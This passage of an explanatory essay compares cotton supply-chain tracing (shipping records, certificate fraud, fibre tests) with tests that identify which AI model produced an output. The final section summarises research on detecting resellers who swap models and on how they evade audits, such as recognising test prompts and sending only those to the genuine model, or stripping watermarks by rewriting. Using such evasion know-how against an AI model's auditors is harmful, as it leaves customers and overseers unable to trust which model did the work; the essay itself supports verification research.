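The study linked Brandix, a Sri Lankan clothing manufacturer, to Huafu through New Lanka Trading. Brandix said it had never dealt with New Lanka. The researchers replied that New Lanka appeared to be the same company as Ocean Lanka, one of Brandix's largest suppliers. Brandix pointed out that the two had different addresses, and passed on Ocean Lanka's assurance that it did not deal with Huafu or Weiqiao.

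Murphy responded with Sri Lankan government records showing frequent shipments from both to Ocean Lanka. The records also contradicted statements by two more of Brandix's suppliers. Teejay had said it moved away from Chinese yarn in September 2020, but it was still receiving shipments from Huafu. Hayleys had said it last bought from Huafu in May 2020, but the records showed a shipment in February 2021.

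The published correspondence with Brandix ends there. It is good evidence that a supplier's certificate can be wrong and that shipping records can expose the error. But it does not show that Huafu's yarn went into Brandix's clothes. Teejay had also told Brandix that the fabric it made for Brandix contained no Chinese yarn, and a shipment to Teejay's mill does not disprove that.

Names and addresses can mislead researchers too, and one wrong name near the start of a supply chain can implicate every brand after it. *Tailoring Responsibility*, a later Sheffield Hallam University study, traced clothing from Xinjiang to Europe. Its researchers had to remove several companies they had included by mistake, along with those companies' customers, and they apologised.

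Several brands explained their links by saying that they nominate their fabrics, meaning the brand chooses the mill and the garment factory has to buy from it. Marc O'Polo said the fabric for its clothes at Aditya Birla, an Indian manufacturer, came from Indian mills using Indian cotton. Aditya Birla later said it had not used Luthai fabric for any of the international brands in the study. Adidas also said its suppliers could use only approved materials, and that none of the five Chinese companies was in its supply chain.

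If these accounts are true, the records correctly linked each brand to a factory and each factory to a Chinese mill, but the mill's fabric went into other customers' clothes. Eileen Fisher similarly said it could not vouch for other brands that shared its factories.

However, a mill nominated by a brand may still use Xinjiang cotton. Two Indonesian manufacturers, Eratex Djaja and Citra Abadi Sejati, confirmed that they bought fabric from Winnitex and said their customers had chosen the mill. They relied on those customers to investigate it and on the mill's declarations that it used no Xinjiang cotton. The brands may rely on the same declarations.

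Other replies confirmed links or reported changes:

- The German brand s.Oliver said it had stopped buying from Lianfa and had ended its indirect business with Weiqiao and Winnitex.
- Everlane found that it had used yarn from Huafu's Vietnamese division. It said the cotton came from outside China and made up less than 1 per cent of its business, but stopped using the yarn anyway.
- Yunus acknowledged that it had partly depended on Chinese yarn. It said it was spending $60 million to double its spinning capacity, and would end its dealings with Chinese yarn suppliers by the end of 2021.

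Everlane's decision is the clearest effect of the study, because the company said it had acted in light of the research. Yunus and s.Oliver had begun changing suppliers earlier, so the American ban or customers' demands may have prompted those changes.

The university published no reply from most of the brands. This is not evidence that the links were correct, because some of the researchers' emails bounced and a company that was still investigating had good reason to say nothing.

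### Combining records with fibre tests

An isotope test could settle some of these disputes because it examines the cloth itself. If Marc O'Polo's shirts tested as Xinjiang cotton, its explanation about Indian fabric would be hard to defend, whatever its purchase orders stated. A positive test does not identify the mill, but shipping records can narrow a long list of possible sources to a few firms whose fabric reached the right factory at the right time.

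Shipping records can also help investigators choose what to test, as NDR's reporters did when they looked for clothes with trade links to Xinjiang. Records can reveal a connection too small for a test to detect, because a mill's purchase of even a few Xinjiang bales might appear in its accounts or in a subsidy report.

Records are also more useful than tests when the concern is who processed the cotton. Murphy cites a Chinese media report that officials had transferred poor ethnic minority workers to a Huafu factory. No fibre test could reveal such a transfer.

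Lacoste and Marks & Spencer told the researchers they used Oritain's origin tests. Lacoste said its programme covered every supplier that used cotton for its products, and that since 2020 it had allowed only cotton from the United States, Australia, Turkey and Peru. Even if every test was clean, Lacoste's manufacturers could still have bought from Chinese mills with ties to Xinjiang, as the study reported. Those mills may have used other cotton for Lacoste's orders, or the manufacturers may have used other mills for those orders.

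Brandix was trying out DNA tests but did not say which kind. A native DNA test would not show where the cotton grew.

### Gaps in the records and lost access

In 2021 Panjiva had shipping data from 19 countries, accounting for about 40 per cent of world merchandise trade by value. China no longer released its shipping records, so the researchers could see a Chinese export only if the receiving country published its own records.

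Gaps in the shipping records affected which manufacturers the study found. Bangladesh was the largest buyer of Chinese cotton, yarn and fabric, at $9.7 billion over four years, but it appears in the study's list only as one of five locations of a single manufacturer. The list includes no manufacturers in the Philippines or Cambodia, but it has more than 20 entries for Indonesia, which bought less than a quarter as much as Bangladesh. A brand that buys from Bangladesh may be missing from the study only because researchers could not see the shipments.

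Shipping records also miss cotton that is traded within China. Another team at the university tried to fill this gap in *Until Nothing Is Left*, a study of the paramilitary Bingtuan. According to Apparel Insider's *Study tracks XPCC cotton across mainland China*, the researchers used online wholesale sites to map where the Bingtuan's cotton went in the first half of 2022. They warned that much more of the region's cotton never appeared on those sites.

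Importers can also ask US customs to withhold their names, and those of their foreign suppliers, from the shipping records it releases. A request lasts two years and is renewable. Firms with the most to hide have the strongest reason to ask, so a brand's absence from the database is weak evidence that it has no links. The public US records also cover only sea freight.

Chinese sources have also become harder to use. Companies and news sites removed pages so often that Murphy and colleagues archived every website they cited. In 2023 some Chinese business-data services, including Wind, cut off foreign customers' access to certain company records. Researchers need such records to show that a mill owns a subsidiary in Xinjiang. Without them, a bill of lading may give researchers only the name of a company they don't recognize.

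In November 2025 British news organisations reported that Sheffield Hallam had told Murphy early that year to stop her work on forced labour in China. The university had lifted the restriction in October and apologised. Murphy accused it of sacrificing academic freedom to protect its recruitment of Chinese students. The university denied that the decision was based on commercial interests and said that difficulty in getting professional insurance had contributed to it.

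The restriction did not remove any shipping records, and other researchers could still subscribe to the databases. But this tracing also needs people who can read Chinese company reports and an institution that will support them when the companies complain. *Laundering Cotton* does not name most of its authors, who chose to remain anonymous in 2021.

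## Traceability platforms and certificates checked against outside evidence

Shipping records can connect a fabric mill to a garment factory, but they do not show which fabric went into which shirt. Traceability platforms are meant to fill that gap by having each firm in the chain record what it buys, makes and sells. Colombage and Sedera (2025), in *The Fallacies in Chain-of-Custody in Sustainable Supply Chain Management*, cite a United Nations study which found that only 34 per cent of clothing and footwear businesses traced their supply chains, and that half of those could trace them only as far as their immediate suppliers.

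### Certificates and tokens

The older kind of record is the transaction certificate, which a certification body issues to record the buyer, seller and volume of one sale of certified material. The newer kind is a digital token. TextileGenesis, one of the main platforms, issues one token, called a Fibrecoin, for each kilogram of certified fibre at its point of origin, as its founder explains in Fashion for Good's *In Conversation with TextileGenesis*. A spinner that buys a tonne of organic cotton receives 1,000 tokens with it and passes tokens on to the fabric mill when it sells the yarn.

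Textile Exchange, which runs several standards for textile materials, offers two traceability systems. Its *Trackit paves the path for the industry to achieve its climate goals* describes dTrackit, which collects certificates in one place, and eTrackit, which replaces them with online transactions. In eTrackit, the seller enters the sale, the buyer confirms it, and the software checks the amounts going into and out of each site against set rules. The first version of eTrackit, which runs on TextileGenesis, went live in September 2024 after a delay that Textile Exchange blamed on "complexities", according to Just Style's *Textile Exchange delays launch of traceability system*, and began with recycled materials rather than new cotton.

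TrusTrace, another platform, gathered data on more than 12.9 million transactions from over 60,000 suppliers in 2024, according to company figures in Fashion Value Chain. Those figures do not measure how much of the data is true.

Textile Exchange's chain of custody covers the site and the transaction. Testing the physical product is optional, for brands that want more assurance, so an ordinary record on the platform is based on documents and site audits.

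### What a shared ledger protects

Some platforms keep their records on a blockchain, a ledger that several parties can hold copies of. The software groups entries into blocks and calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each block and the hash of the block before it. Changing one digit in an old entry changes that block's hash, which no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Anyone who has kept a copy can spot the change. The business school INSEAD describes the ledger in one TextileGenesis project as "tamper-resistant" and permanent.

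Suppose a cotton gin records 100 tonnes of organic lint, but 40 tonnes of it came from non-organic farms. The ledger proves when the gin entered the figure and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the figure is true, because the software hashes false numbers the same way as true ones. Every later firm can then pass on tokens for 100 tonnes in good faith.

The buyer's confirmation gives some protection, because a spinner that received only 60 tonnes has no reason to confirm 100. However, a spinner that received 100 tonnes may be unable to tell that 40 of them were ordinary cotton, and a spinner taking part in the fraud would confirm the sale anyway.

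### Checking volumes

Comparing volumes can expose some false entries without anyone touching the cotton. A mill cannot make 100 tonnes of yarn from 100 tonnes of lint, because cleaning and carding remove dirt and short fibres. If a mill loses a share *w* of its lint, *L* tonnes can yield at most

*Y* = *L* × (1 − *w*)

tonnes of yarn. With a loss of 12 per cent, chosen here for illustration, 100 tonnes of certified lint yields 88 tonnes. If the mill had no certified cotton in stock but sells 95 tonnes of certified yarn, at least 7 tonnes must have come from somewhere else.

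The real loss varies with the cotton and the type of yarn, so the platform has to leave a margin. If mills lose between 10 and 15 per cent, the platform must accept up to 90 tonnes of yarn from 100 tonnes of cotton to avoid rejecting the output of an efficient mill. A mill that loses 15 per cent makes 85 tonnes, so it can add 5 tonnes of ordinary yarn and still pass. If three firms in a row each inflated the volume by 5 per cent, the total would grow by almost 16 per cent (1.05³).

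Volume checks cannot detect a straight swap. Suppose the mill buys 100 tonnes of certified lint and 100 tonnes of ordinary cotton, spins them separately and gets 88 tonnes of yarn from each. It then sells the ordinary yarn with the tokens. The platform shows 100 tonnes in and 88 tonnes out, as it would for an honest mill.

The swap is profitable if the mill can also sell the genuine yarn at a premium, for example under a standard that the platform does not cover. (eTrackit tracks only material certified to Textile Exchange's standards.) A mill could also keep its American cotton for customers who test their yarn and send Xinjiang cotton with American paperwork to those who do not.

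### Forged organic certificates in India

A mill that swaps cotton has to buy the certified lint first, but fraudsters in India avoided that expense by forging the certificates. The Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS) covers the processing of organic fibre after harvest, and relied on an Indian government agency's system to certify the raw cotton. On October 30, 2020, GOTS (2020) announced that it had found fake certificates based on the agency's templates. Their QR codes led to a clone of the agency's website, which made the certificates look authentic.

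GOTS knew for certain of 20,000 tonnes of fake material, about a sixth of India's organic output according to DFU Publications' *The Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS)*. At one token per kilogram, a platform that accepted certificates for that material would have issued 20 million tokens, and the volumes could still have matched at every later stage. Scanning the code proved nothing because the forger had supplied both the certificate and the link. To verify a certificate, a buyer would have had to go to the agency's real website or ask the agency directly.

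The body that accredits GOTS's certifiers found the fakes during routine surveillance audits. GOTS banned 11 companies, ended its contract with one certification body and told the others to cancel certificates that depended on the fakes. It also began doing its own check of every certificate for raw organic material before the material entered its supply chain.

The forgeries continued, and in October 2024 KNN India reported that GOTS had banned five more Indian companies for two years. They had used forged certificates and documents from a shipping company that did not exist, so the goods had not moved as the papers described.

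GOTS has also tightened its rules for gins. Oregon Tilth's *New Policy Updates for Global Organic Textile (GOTS)* lists the new rules, from which American gins are exempt. A gin may buy only from farms or farm groups within 500 kilometres and must enter all incoming cotton in a registry. Each certificate must list the farms and the harvest period, and it expires after a year. These rules make forgery harder, because an inspector can visit a named farm and compare its land with the amount of cotton sold in its name.

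### Mass balance and physical tracing

Mass balance allows the mill's swap because the volumes of certified cotton bought and sold still match, though the same swap would be fraud on a platform that promises to follow the physical cotton. The Better Cotton Initiative used mass balance for years. It suits the programme's original purpose, because a brand that pays for 100 tonnes supports 100 tonnes of certified farming somewhere, even if the fibre ends up in another company's shirts.

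In October 2025 the Better Cotton Initiative acknowledged that under mass balance the physical origin of a product's cotton "cannot be guaranteed". Its old product label meant that a brand supported the programme, even if the product contained no Better Cotton. The initiative's rules on claims gave brands until May 2026 to take that label out of circulation.

The organisation launched physical tracing in November 2023 but kept mass balance as an option. Firms can now choose among four sets of rules.

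| System | What firms may mix | What the volume supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mass balance | Certified cotton with any other | A matching purchase of certified cotton |
| Controlled blending | Certified and conventional cotton in one production batch | A stated percentage of the batch |
| Segregation, several countries | Certified cotton from different countries | Certified cotton only |
| Segregation, one country | Certified cotton from that country | Certified cotton from one country |

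Two years after the launch, the Better Cotton Initiative announced that more than half of its cotton entering supply chains was traceable. But only about 23,000 tonnes had been traced from gins to brands, and only 17 brands had received any. Inditex, the owner of Zara, used 205,000 tonnes of the programme's cotton in 2022 alone, according to Earthsight, a British non-profit that investigates environmental and human rights abuses. The "more than half" figure apparently counts cotton that has a traceable record when it enters the supply chain, whether or not that record follows it to a brand. Delay explains part of the gap, since cotton takes nine to 12 months on average to get from gin to retailer. The amount reaching brands is also growing fast, from a total of 90 tonnes by November 2024.

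The tracing also starts at the gin. The Better Cotton Initiative's *2024-25 Annual Report* (2025) promised to extend it to farms "soon". Just Style reported that by January 2026 every firm sourcing the physically traced cotton was certified, while just over 30 per cent of the farms and producer units supplying the programme had passed an audit.

If the gin's figure is wrong, every later record is wrong too. A former employee alleged in Earthsight's *Revealed* (2024) that nobody verified the volumes gins entered on the programme's platform. Up to 4,000 smallholders could share one code, so an error was hard to trace to a farm. According to the former employee, some gins entered more certified cotton than they had bought, and staff in the European offices of Better Cotton, as the organisation was then called, altered the numbers until they matched. Better Cotton replied that its staff could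 not change any data and that both parties had to confirm each transaction.

Earthsight published no database records to support the claim of manipulation, and one unnamed critic of the management is weak evidence. A ledger with copies held outside the organisation could have settled whether staff changed the numbers, but not whether the gins had bought the cotton. The only evidence in the reply on that point was the confirmation by both parties.

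### Certified farms in Brazil

Earthsight's *Fashion Crimes*, published in April 2024, concerned cotton from farms with genuine certificates, unlike the false ones in the Indian case. Earthsight used shipping records to trace 816,000 tonnes of cotton that two large producers, SLC Agrícola and the Horita Group, exported directly from the Brazilian state of Bahia between 2014 and 2023. It estimated that the companies exported well over 1.5 million tonnes in total, with the rest going through intermediaries. It often could not trace the cotton beyond a trader or yarn maker, or beyond a country such as China that releases no export records.

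The investigators nevertheless identified eight Asian manufacturers that used the two companies' cotton and supplied clothes or home textiles to H&M, Inditex or both. The two companies provided 19 to 42 per cent of the raw cotton that Interloop imported into Pakistan, and 4 to 29 per cent of what Kahatex imported into Indonesia. Like the links in Murphy's study, these figures are evidence only of exposure. Inditex said its suppliers had told it they did not buy directly from Brazilian producers, but Earthsight had records of individual shipments that contradicted this. H&M, which shares several of those suppliers, did not deny the links.

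Earthsight accused the two producers of illegal deforestation and of profiting from land taken from traditional communities. Both denied wrongdoing. Better Cotton commissioned an audit from Peterson, an inspection firm, and published a *Summary of Findings of the Independent Audit* (2024). The auditors examined three farms, using maps, satellite images, official documents and interviews with the two producers, the Brazilian growers' association and Better Cotton. They considered seven allegations and found no breach of the standard on any of them.

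The audit is weaker on land rights than that result suggests. Brazilian law requires landowners to keep part of their land under native vegetation, and this reserve can be away from the farm. Earthsight linked SLC's Paysandu farm to a reserve at Capão do Modesto, where Bahia's attorney general has described a serious case of land grabbing. The audit's response was that the farm was far from the community there. Both statements can be true because the dispute is about the reserve, not the cotton field.

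The auditors also relied on the farms' entries in an environmental registry. ISPN, a Brazilian conservation group, told Earthsight that these entries are made by landowners themselves and do not establish ownership. The audit did not cover the companies that own the farms. Its summary described engagement with affected communities as "ongoing", but Better Cotton later admitted that nobody had contacted the communities named in Earthsight's report.

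The parties disagreed about how many farms were certified. Better Cotton told Earthsight that the two companies had three, the growers' association counted 14 in Bahia, and the companies said all their production was certified. In September 2024, Better Cotton (2024) gave a new figure of 33 farms, only three of which had held licences in the periods at issue. Different dates may explain some of the discrepancy. According to Earthsight, however, all parties agreed that Horita's Centúria farm, on the disputed Estrondo estate, was certified. None of the three farms in the audit is on that estate, so the audit cannot clear Horita of the allegations there.

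A platform that traced cotton to the farm would have let H&M look up the farm's owner and any lawsuits. At the time, Better Cotton could trace cotton only to its country of origin. But records of cotton sales could not have shown who had the right to the land.

The investigation prompted some changes. H&M said it had "failed in our responsibility", and Inditex demanded more openness from Better Cotton. Better Cotton promised to examine the companies behind large farms as well as the farms themselves, and to make periodic checks in countries where it recognises another body's standard. A year later, texfash's *Better Cotton Remains in Denial a Year after Brazil Scandal Investigation* described the issue as "all but forgotten".

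### Pilots and independent studies

Most of the published evidence that traceability systems work comes from the companies that sell or sponsor them. The best-known trial for cotton is the Organic Cotton Traceability Pilot, which ran in India from January to September 2019 with support from C&A, Kering, PVH and Zalando. Trellis' *Can forensics tech solve the mystery of supply chain traceability?* describes the four technologies it tested: a DNA marker, an edible non-DNA marker, fluorescent fibres, and an analysis of the microbes naturally present on cotton. A blockchain recorded the transactions.

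The organisers reported success. According to Fashion for Good's *Organic Cotton Traceability Pilot*, the project traced 75 tonnes of cotton and verified markers at each stage. Trellis reported that the edible marker worked from farm to shop, while some others could be used only at certain steps. Kering's representative said the technologies had survived harsh processing.

That is useful, but the organisers had chosen the suppliers and knew which cotton carried a marker. Trellis does not mention any attempt to cheat, such as adding unmarked cotton to some batches. The pilot also covered only 75 tonnes, less than 0.4 per cent of the fake organic material that GOTS found the following year.

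In a more independent study, Colombage and Sedera interviewed experts at a clothing manufacturer that was testing digital and physical tracing together. They concluded that true transparency remained difficult to achieve even with the best technology and intentions. Interviews at one company can show why a system runs into trouble, but not how many of its records are false.

Securing Industry reported that Textile Exchange was due to test eTrackit across several platforms in 2025, with TrusTrace, Retraced and Peterson Technologies joining TextileGenesis. No results appear to be public, and no outside auditor appears to have published an error rate for the records held by TextileGenesis or TrusTrace.

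### Fibre tests attached to platform records

Several companies now combine platform records with tests of the cotton. *CottonConnect and Haelixa Join Hands for Better Traceability of Cotton* (texfash) describes a scheme that pairs Haelixa's DNA marker with TraceBale, a platform that records the cotton's journey from the farm group to the finished product. In February 2026 Recover, a maker of recycled cotton, announced a similar combination of physical tracers and TextileGenesis tokens, according to Textile Insights' *Recover And TextileGenesis Partner To Digitally Trace Recycled Fibre Supply Chains* (2026).

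Different tests detect different kinds of fraud. The table covers cases where the marker is added at the gin and survives processing, and where the laboratory has a good reference library for its isotope test.

| Fraud | Volume check | Added marker | Isotope test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill sells more yarn than its lint could yield | Flags it, beyond the margin | May show dilution if measured | May miss it, especially if the extra cotton is local |
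| Mill swaps in cotton from another region | Passes | Not found | Likely to flag it if the regions differ chemically |
| Gin sells local conventional cotton as organic | Passes if the certificates match | Found | Passes |

A test for genetic modification could expose the fraud at the gin, because organic farmers are not allowed to plant modified cotton. Oregon Tilth, which certifies to GOTS, takes samples for this purpose before ginning. But conventional cotton that is not genetically modified would also pass the test. Because the certifier OEKO-TEX accepts contamination of up to 4.9 per cent, it decided to stop printing "GMO not detectable" on its organic cotton certificates, according to its *New regulations 2026 ORGANIC COTTON*.

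Nobody appears to report how often fibre tests contradict platform records. The published case studies describe matches. For example, texfash's *Haelixa Makes Egyptian Cotton Product Traceable under UNECE Project* reports that tests confirmed the marker in samples of lint, yarn and fabric. A company has little reason to publicise a failure, and a supplier that chooses its own samples is unlikely to submit one that would fail. The study of 822 products does not give the rate either, because its published results do not separate products with platform records from those without.

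Measuring the share of false records would not be very expensive. If an auditor picked 100 batches at random, sealed the samples and found no contradictions, the share would probably be below about 3 per cent, because a higher share would have produced at least one contradiction 95 times out of 100. If the test missed one false record in ten, the limit would rise to about 3.3 per cent. The auditor would also need to know how often the test contradicts true records before treating a contradiction as a false record.

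### The EU's digital product passport

The European Union plans to require a digital product passport for textiles, an electronic record of a product's materials, chemicals, repair and disposal. Colombage and Sedera put its introduction between 2026 and 2030, with clothing among the priorities. In January 2026 the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) described the requirements as still forthcoming. The obstacles it listed include low digitisation, gaps in the data, confidentiality and a lack of common data standards. These problems are likely to be worst among the small gins and farms where a false entry is hardest to catch.

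## Tests that identify the AI model behind an output

The wording of an AI model's answers carries some trace of the model, much as cotton fibre does of where it grew. Researchers have developed tests for this trace mainly to check companies that sell access to models. A customer's program sends such a company a prompt and the name of a model, and gets text back. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that nothing in this exchange proves that the named model wrote the answer. The company may buy from another reseller, and any firm in the chain can save money by substituting a cheaper model. An orchestrator's claim that a subagent ran on a particular model raises the same doubt.

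### Comparing two sets of answers

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two samples of answers. Their test works roughly as follows:

1. The auditor sends a set of prompts, several times each, to a copy of the claimed model from a trusted source.
2. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service under test.
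3. Software calculates a distance between the two sets of answers.
4. It shuffles all the answers into two random sets, recalculates the distance, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times.
5. It flags the service if the real distance is larger than, say, 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

The distance in step 3 is the test statistic. If *S* is the average similarity between pairs of answers, *r* the reference set and *t* the set from the service, the statistic is

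*D* = *S*(*r*, *r*) + *S*(*t*, *t*) − 2 × *S*(*r*, *t*)

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The claimed model answers red 70 per cent of the time and blue 30 per cent, while the service answers red 40 per cent and blue 60 per cent. If identical answers score 1 and different ones score 0, the average similarity is 0.58 within the reference set, 0.52 within the service's set and 0.46 between the two. *D* is then 0.18, whereas it would be about zero if the service used the claimed model. For longer texts, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same word fragment or character.

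The test's false alarm rate is the share of honest services it flags, which equals one minus its specificity. Its power is the share of substitutions it detects, which is its sensitivity. The auditor sets the false alarm rate in advance, at 5 per cent in this example, but cannot set the power directly, because power depends on how much the models differ and on the number of answers.

In simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles. With an average of ten answers per fragment, the test's median power was 77.4 per cent against altered versions of a model. Some of these versions carried a watermark, and others were quantized, meaning they stored the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The test always detected a swap between entirely different models, but its power was only about 75 per cent for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

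The team then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes these models, so the researchers could run the reference copies themselves. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. With their false alarm rate of 1 per cent, they would expect less than one flag by chance. But a flag shows only that the service's answers differ from the reference copy's, which could be due to quantization or an error in the settings.

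One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses this connection, and the team published its software, so a sceptic can repeat the test. Outsiders cannot repeat a commercial cotton laboratory's tests against its reference library.

### Small changes and mixed sources

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a provider could avoid detection. They trained classifiers, programs that learn to recognise a model's style, to distinguish full models from quantized versions. The classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same method was about 98 per cent accurate at telling entirely different models apart.

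They also simulated a provider that used a quantized model for only some requests. When it did so for one request in five, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution only about 5 per cent of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. At that level of substitution, a flag from the test is no evidence that a provider is dishonest.

Cotton laboratories have the same difficulty with small admixtures. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for blended cotton to estimate *q*, the share of requests that a reseller diverts to a substitute model. The frequency of an answer replaces the delta value, and *q* replaces the share of fibre. The test asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. It puts five such questions to the service 50 times each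 and compares the replies with 1,000 stored answers per question from the claimed model.

The researchers tried all 240 combinations of claimed model and substitute among 16 recent models. They give detailed results for four claimed models, and the test reached the right decision more than 99.5 per cent of the time for each. An audit of one of these four models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

They simulated replies from mixtures of models using their stored answers. When half the requests went to a substitute, the estimate of *q* was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 replies per question, and by less than two with 500. This is much better than an isotope laboratory could expect with blended cotton, because each question yields frequencies for several answers, which gives the auditor more equations, and asking again costs almost nothing. However, the simulation assumed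 that the reseller diverted the same share of every kind of request and that the substitute was one of the 16 models.

A reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a simple classifier could spot 98 per cent of test questions of several common kinds while mistaking 1 per cent of ordinary requests for tests. A garment supplier that chooses its own samples for the laboratory can similarly submit only genuine ones.

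### Tests of resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the official service is unavailable. They identified 17, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models from each of three resellers with LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of prompts and finds the model in its library with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model the reseller claimed to provide. For example, the model one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini answered most like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

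Zhang and colleagues published error rates, unlike the laboratories that tested the 822 cotton products. They set up six services, three running the advertised model and three running a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly reported a substitution in 3 per cent of tests on the first group and missed the substitution in 5 per cent of tests on the second. With those rates, the prevalence formula used for the cotton products gives a true share of 47 per cent, almost the same as the raw result.

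That correction assumes that LLMmap is as accurate on real resellers as it was on these six services, which covered only three claimed models. Two services sold as "mini" models matched the larger, more expensive versions, which is odd because a reseller would have little reason to provide them. Like the nearest-neighbour rule for cotton, LLMmap also gives a closest match even when nothing in its library matches the service well. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a match as evidence "consistent with" substitution, much as a cotton laboratory would.

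A match with the claimed model does not guarantee quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own reference at all three resellers, but for unknown reasons its score on medical exam questions fell from 84 per cent on the official service to about 37 per cent.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that can return several candidate models, which avoids the false precision of always naming one. The method eliminates candidates until the remaining ones show no statistically detectable difference in how close they are to the tested model. A cotton laboratory could similarly list every region in its library that fits a sample, rather than only confirming the region the supplier claims.

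### When the reference answers do not fit

Reference answers are a fair comparison only if the model produced them under similar conditions. Providers often add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. An orchestrator also gives instructions to its subagents. Either set of instructions can change the answers enough that a service using the model it claims to use appears to be using a different one.

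Miao and colleagues tested the audits by keeping the model the same and changing its instructions or settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 per cent of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as a new persona or a long neutral text before the question.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such false alarms by testing a model's actions instead of its wording. They offered the model several equivalent tools, such as three that create calendar entries, and recorded which one it picked. With added system prompts, their test wrongly flagged honest services 7 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Gao and colleagues' test. They compared the tests on only five models.

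Earlier text in a conversation causes errors in the other direction. Tian had one model begin a conversation and another take it over, and found that the second imitated the first's style. The table shows how often a classifier detected that a reply did not come from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Substitute | In its own conversation | After taking over from Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
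| MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |

The loss was much smaller when the first model was GPT-6.1 Sol, so its size depends on the models involved. But a subagent usually starts from text an orchestrator wrote, and may pick up some of its style. If the orchestrator then rewrites the subagent's findings for the final report, the user may see little of the subagent's wording.

Long conversations also produced false alarms. Tian asked models for random numbers late in a conversation and compared the replies with reference answers from fresh conversations. The test flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28 per cent of sessions and the genuine Gemma, a Google model, in all of them.

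Tian's solution is to collect reference answers from the same conversation. At each tested turn, the auditor sends everything up to that point to the official model four times, then ranks the service's reply against those four answers by how closely each resembles the claimed model's style. A reply from the claimed model is equally likely to take any of the five places. A single last place is therefore weak evidence, but an honest service would come last four times in a row only once in 625 cases. In trials on two commercial models, the method wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of honest sessions and detected 81 per cent of substitutions after four turns. To use it on a subagent, an auditor would need everything the subagent had received, which only a run log would contain.

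Reference answers also go out of date, because a provider may change a model without telling its customers. An honest reseller could then fail a test based on old answers. Gao and colleagues' test can detect such a change if the auditor uses the service's own earlier answers as the reference. Replacing outdated answers is far cheaper than sampling a new cotton harvest. Miao and colleagues put the cost of a full reference set at less than a dollar for each of four models. But nobody can collect new answers from a version once its provider withdraws it, so an auditor checking past work from that version needs answers saved before then.

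If only the provider has a copy of the model, the reference answers have to come from the provider's official service. The test can then expose a dishonest reseller, but it cannot show that the provider itself runs the model it advertises.

### Watermarks

A fingerprint is a trace that a model leaves naturally, and a watermark is a signal that someone adds on purpose (*AdaptPrint*, 2026). In cotton testing, a fingerprint corresponds to the fiber's isotope ratios and a watermark to an added DNA marker.

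A common type of text watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two groups, with a new split at each word, and makes the model slightly favour one group. Readers are unlikely to notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. If the groups are equal in size, 200 words of unwatermarked text should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 would be more than five standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely by chance.

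Like the marker at the gin, a watermark works only if someone adds it beforehand, and it does not show what else went into the final product. Heavy rewriting can remove it. Cai and colleagues add that a provider may use the same watermark on several models, in which case finding it does not show which one produced the output.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses that problem by having each model put its own watermark in a summary. The method detected most substitutions between Qwen and Llama models, including those between different-sized models from the same family, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It still requires whoever runs the model to cooperate.

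A related technique is to train a model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, which *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes as a way to verify ownership. An auditor can use this to identify a model they can query, but not to determine which model wrote an existing text.

### Evidence from the computation itself

In verifiable inference, an auditor asks for evidence of the computation that produced a model's answers, rather than judging the model by the answers themselves. One version runs the model in a protected area of a chip, which issues a signed statement of the software and model it has loaded. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model, the system generated less than 3 per cent fewer words per second while handling 64 requests at once. The main obstacle is that providers have to offer the service. Customers must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

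A provider could instead supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer. According to *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), such proofs require 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as generating the answer.

The paper studies a method that takes less computation. The provider records a summary of the model's internal activity and commits to it with a hash before learning which parts the auditor will check. If the provider had to produce this evidence only after the auditor asked for it, it could serve customers with a cheaper model and run the advertised one just for the auditor.

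Verifiable inference can tie a particular answer to a particular model, which a two-sample comparison cannot do. A provider that passes Gao and colleagues' test may still use another model later for a subagent's work.

### Two agents running the same model

A model is a set of learned numbers, whereas an agent is a running copy of a model with instructions, tools and a task. An orchestrator can start twenty subagents from one model. If two of them, A and B, have the same instructions, settings and inputs, every possible answer is equally likely from either:

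*P*(answer | A) / *P*(answer | B) = 1

An answer therefore does not change the odds that A, rather than B, wrote it. Collecting a thousand answers does not help either, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.

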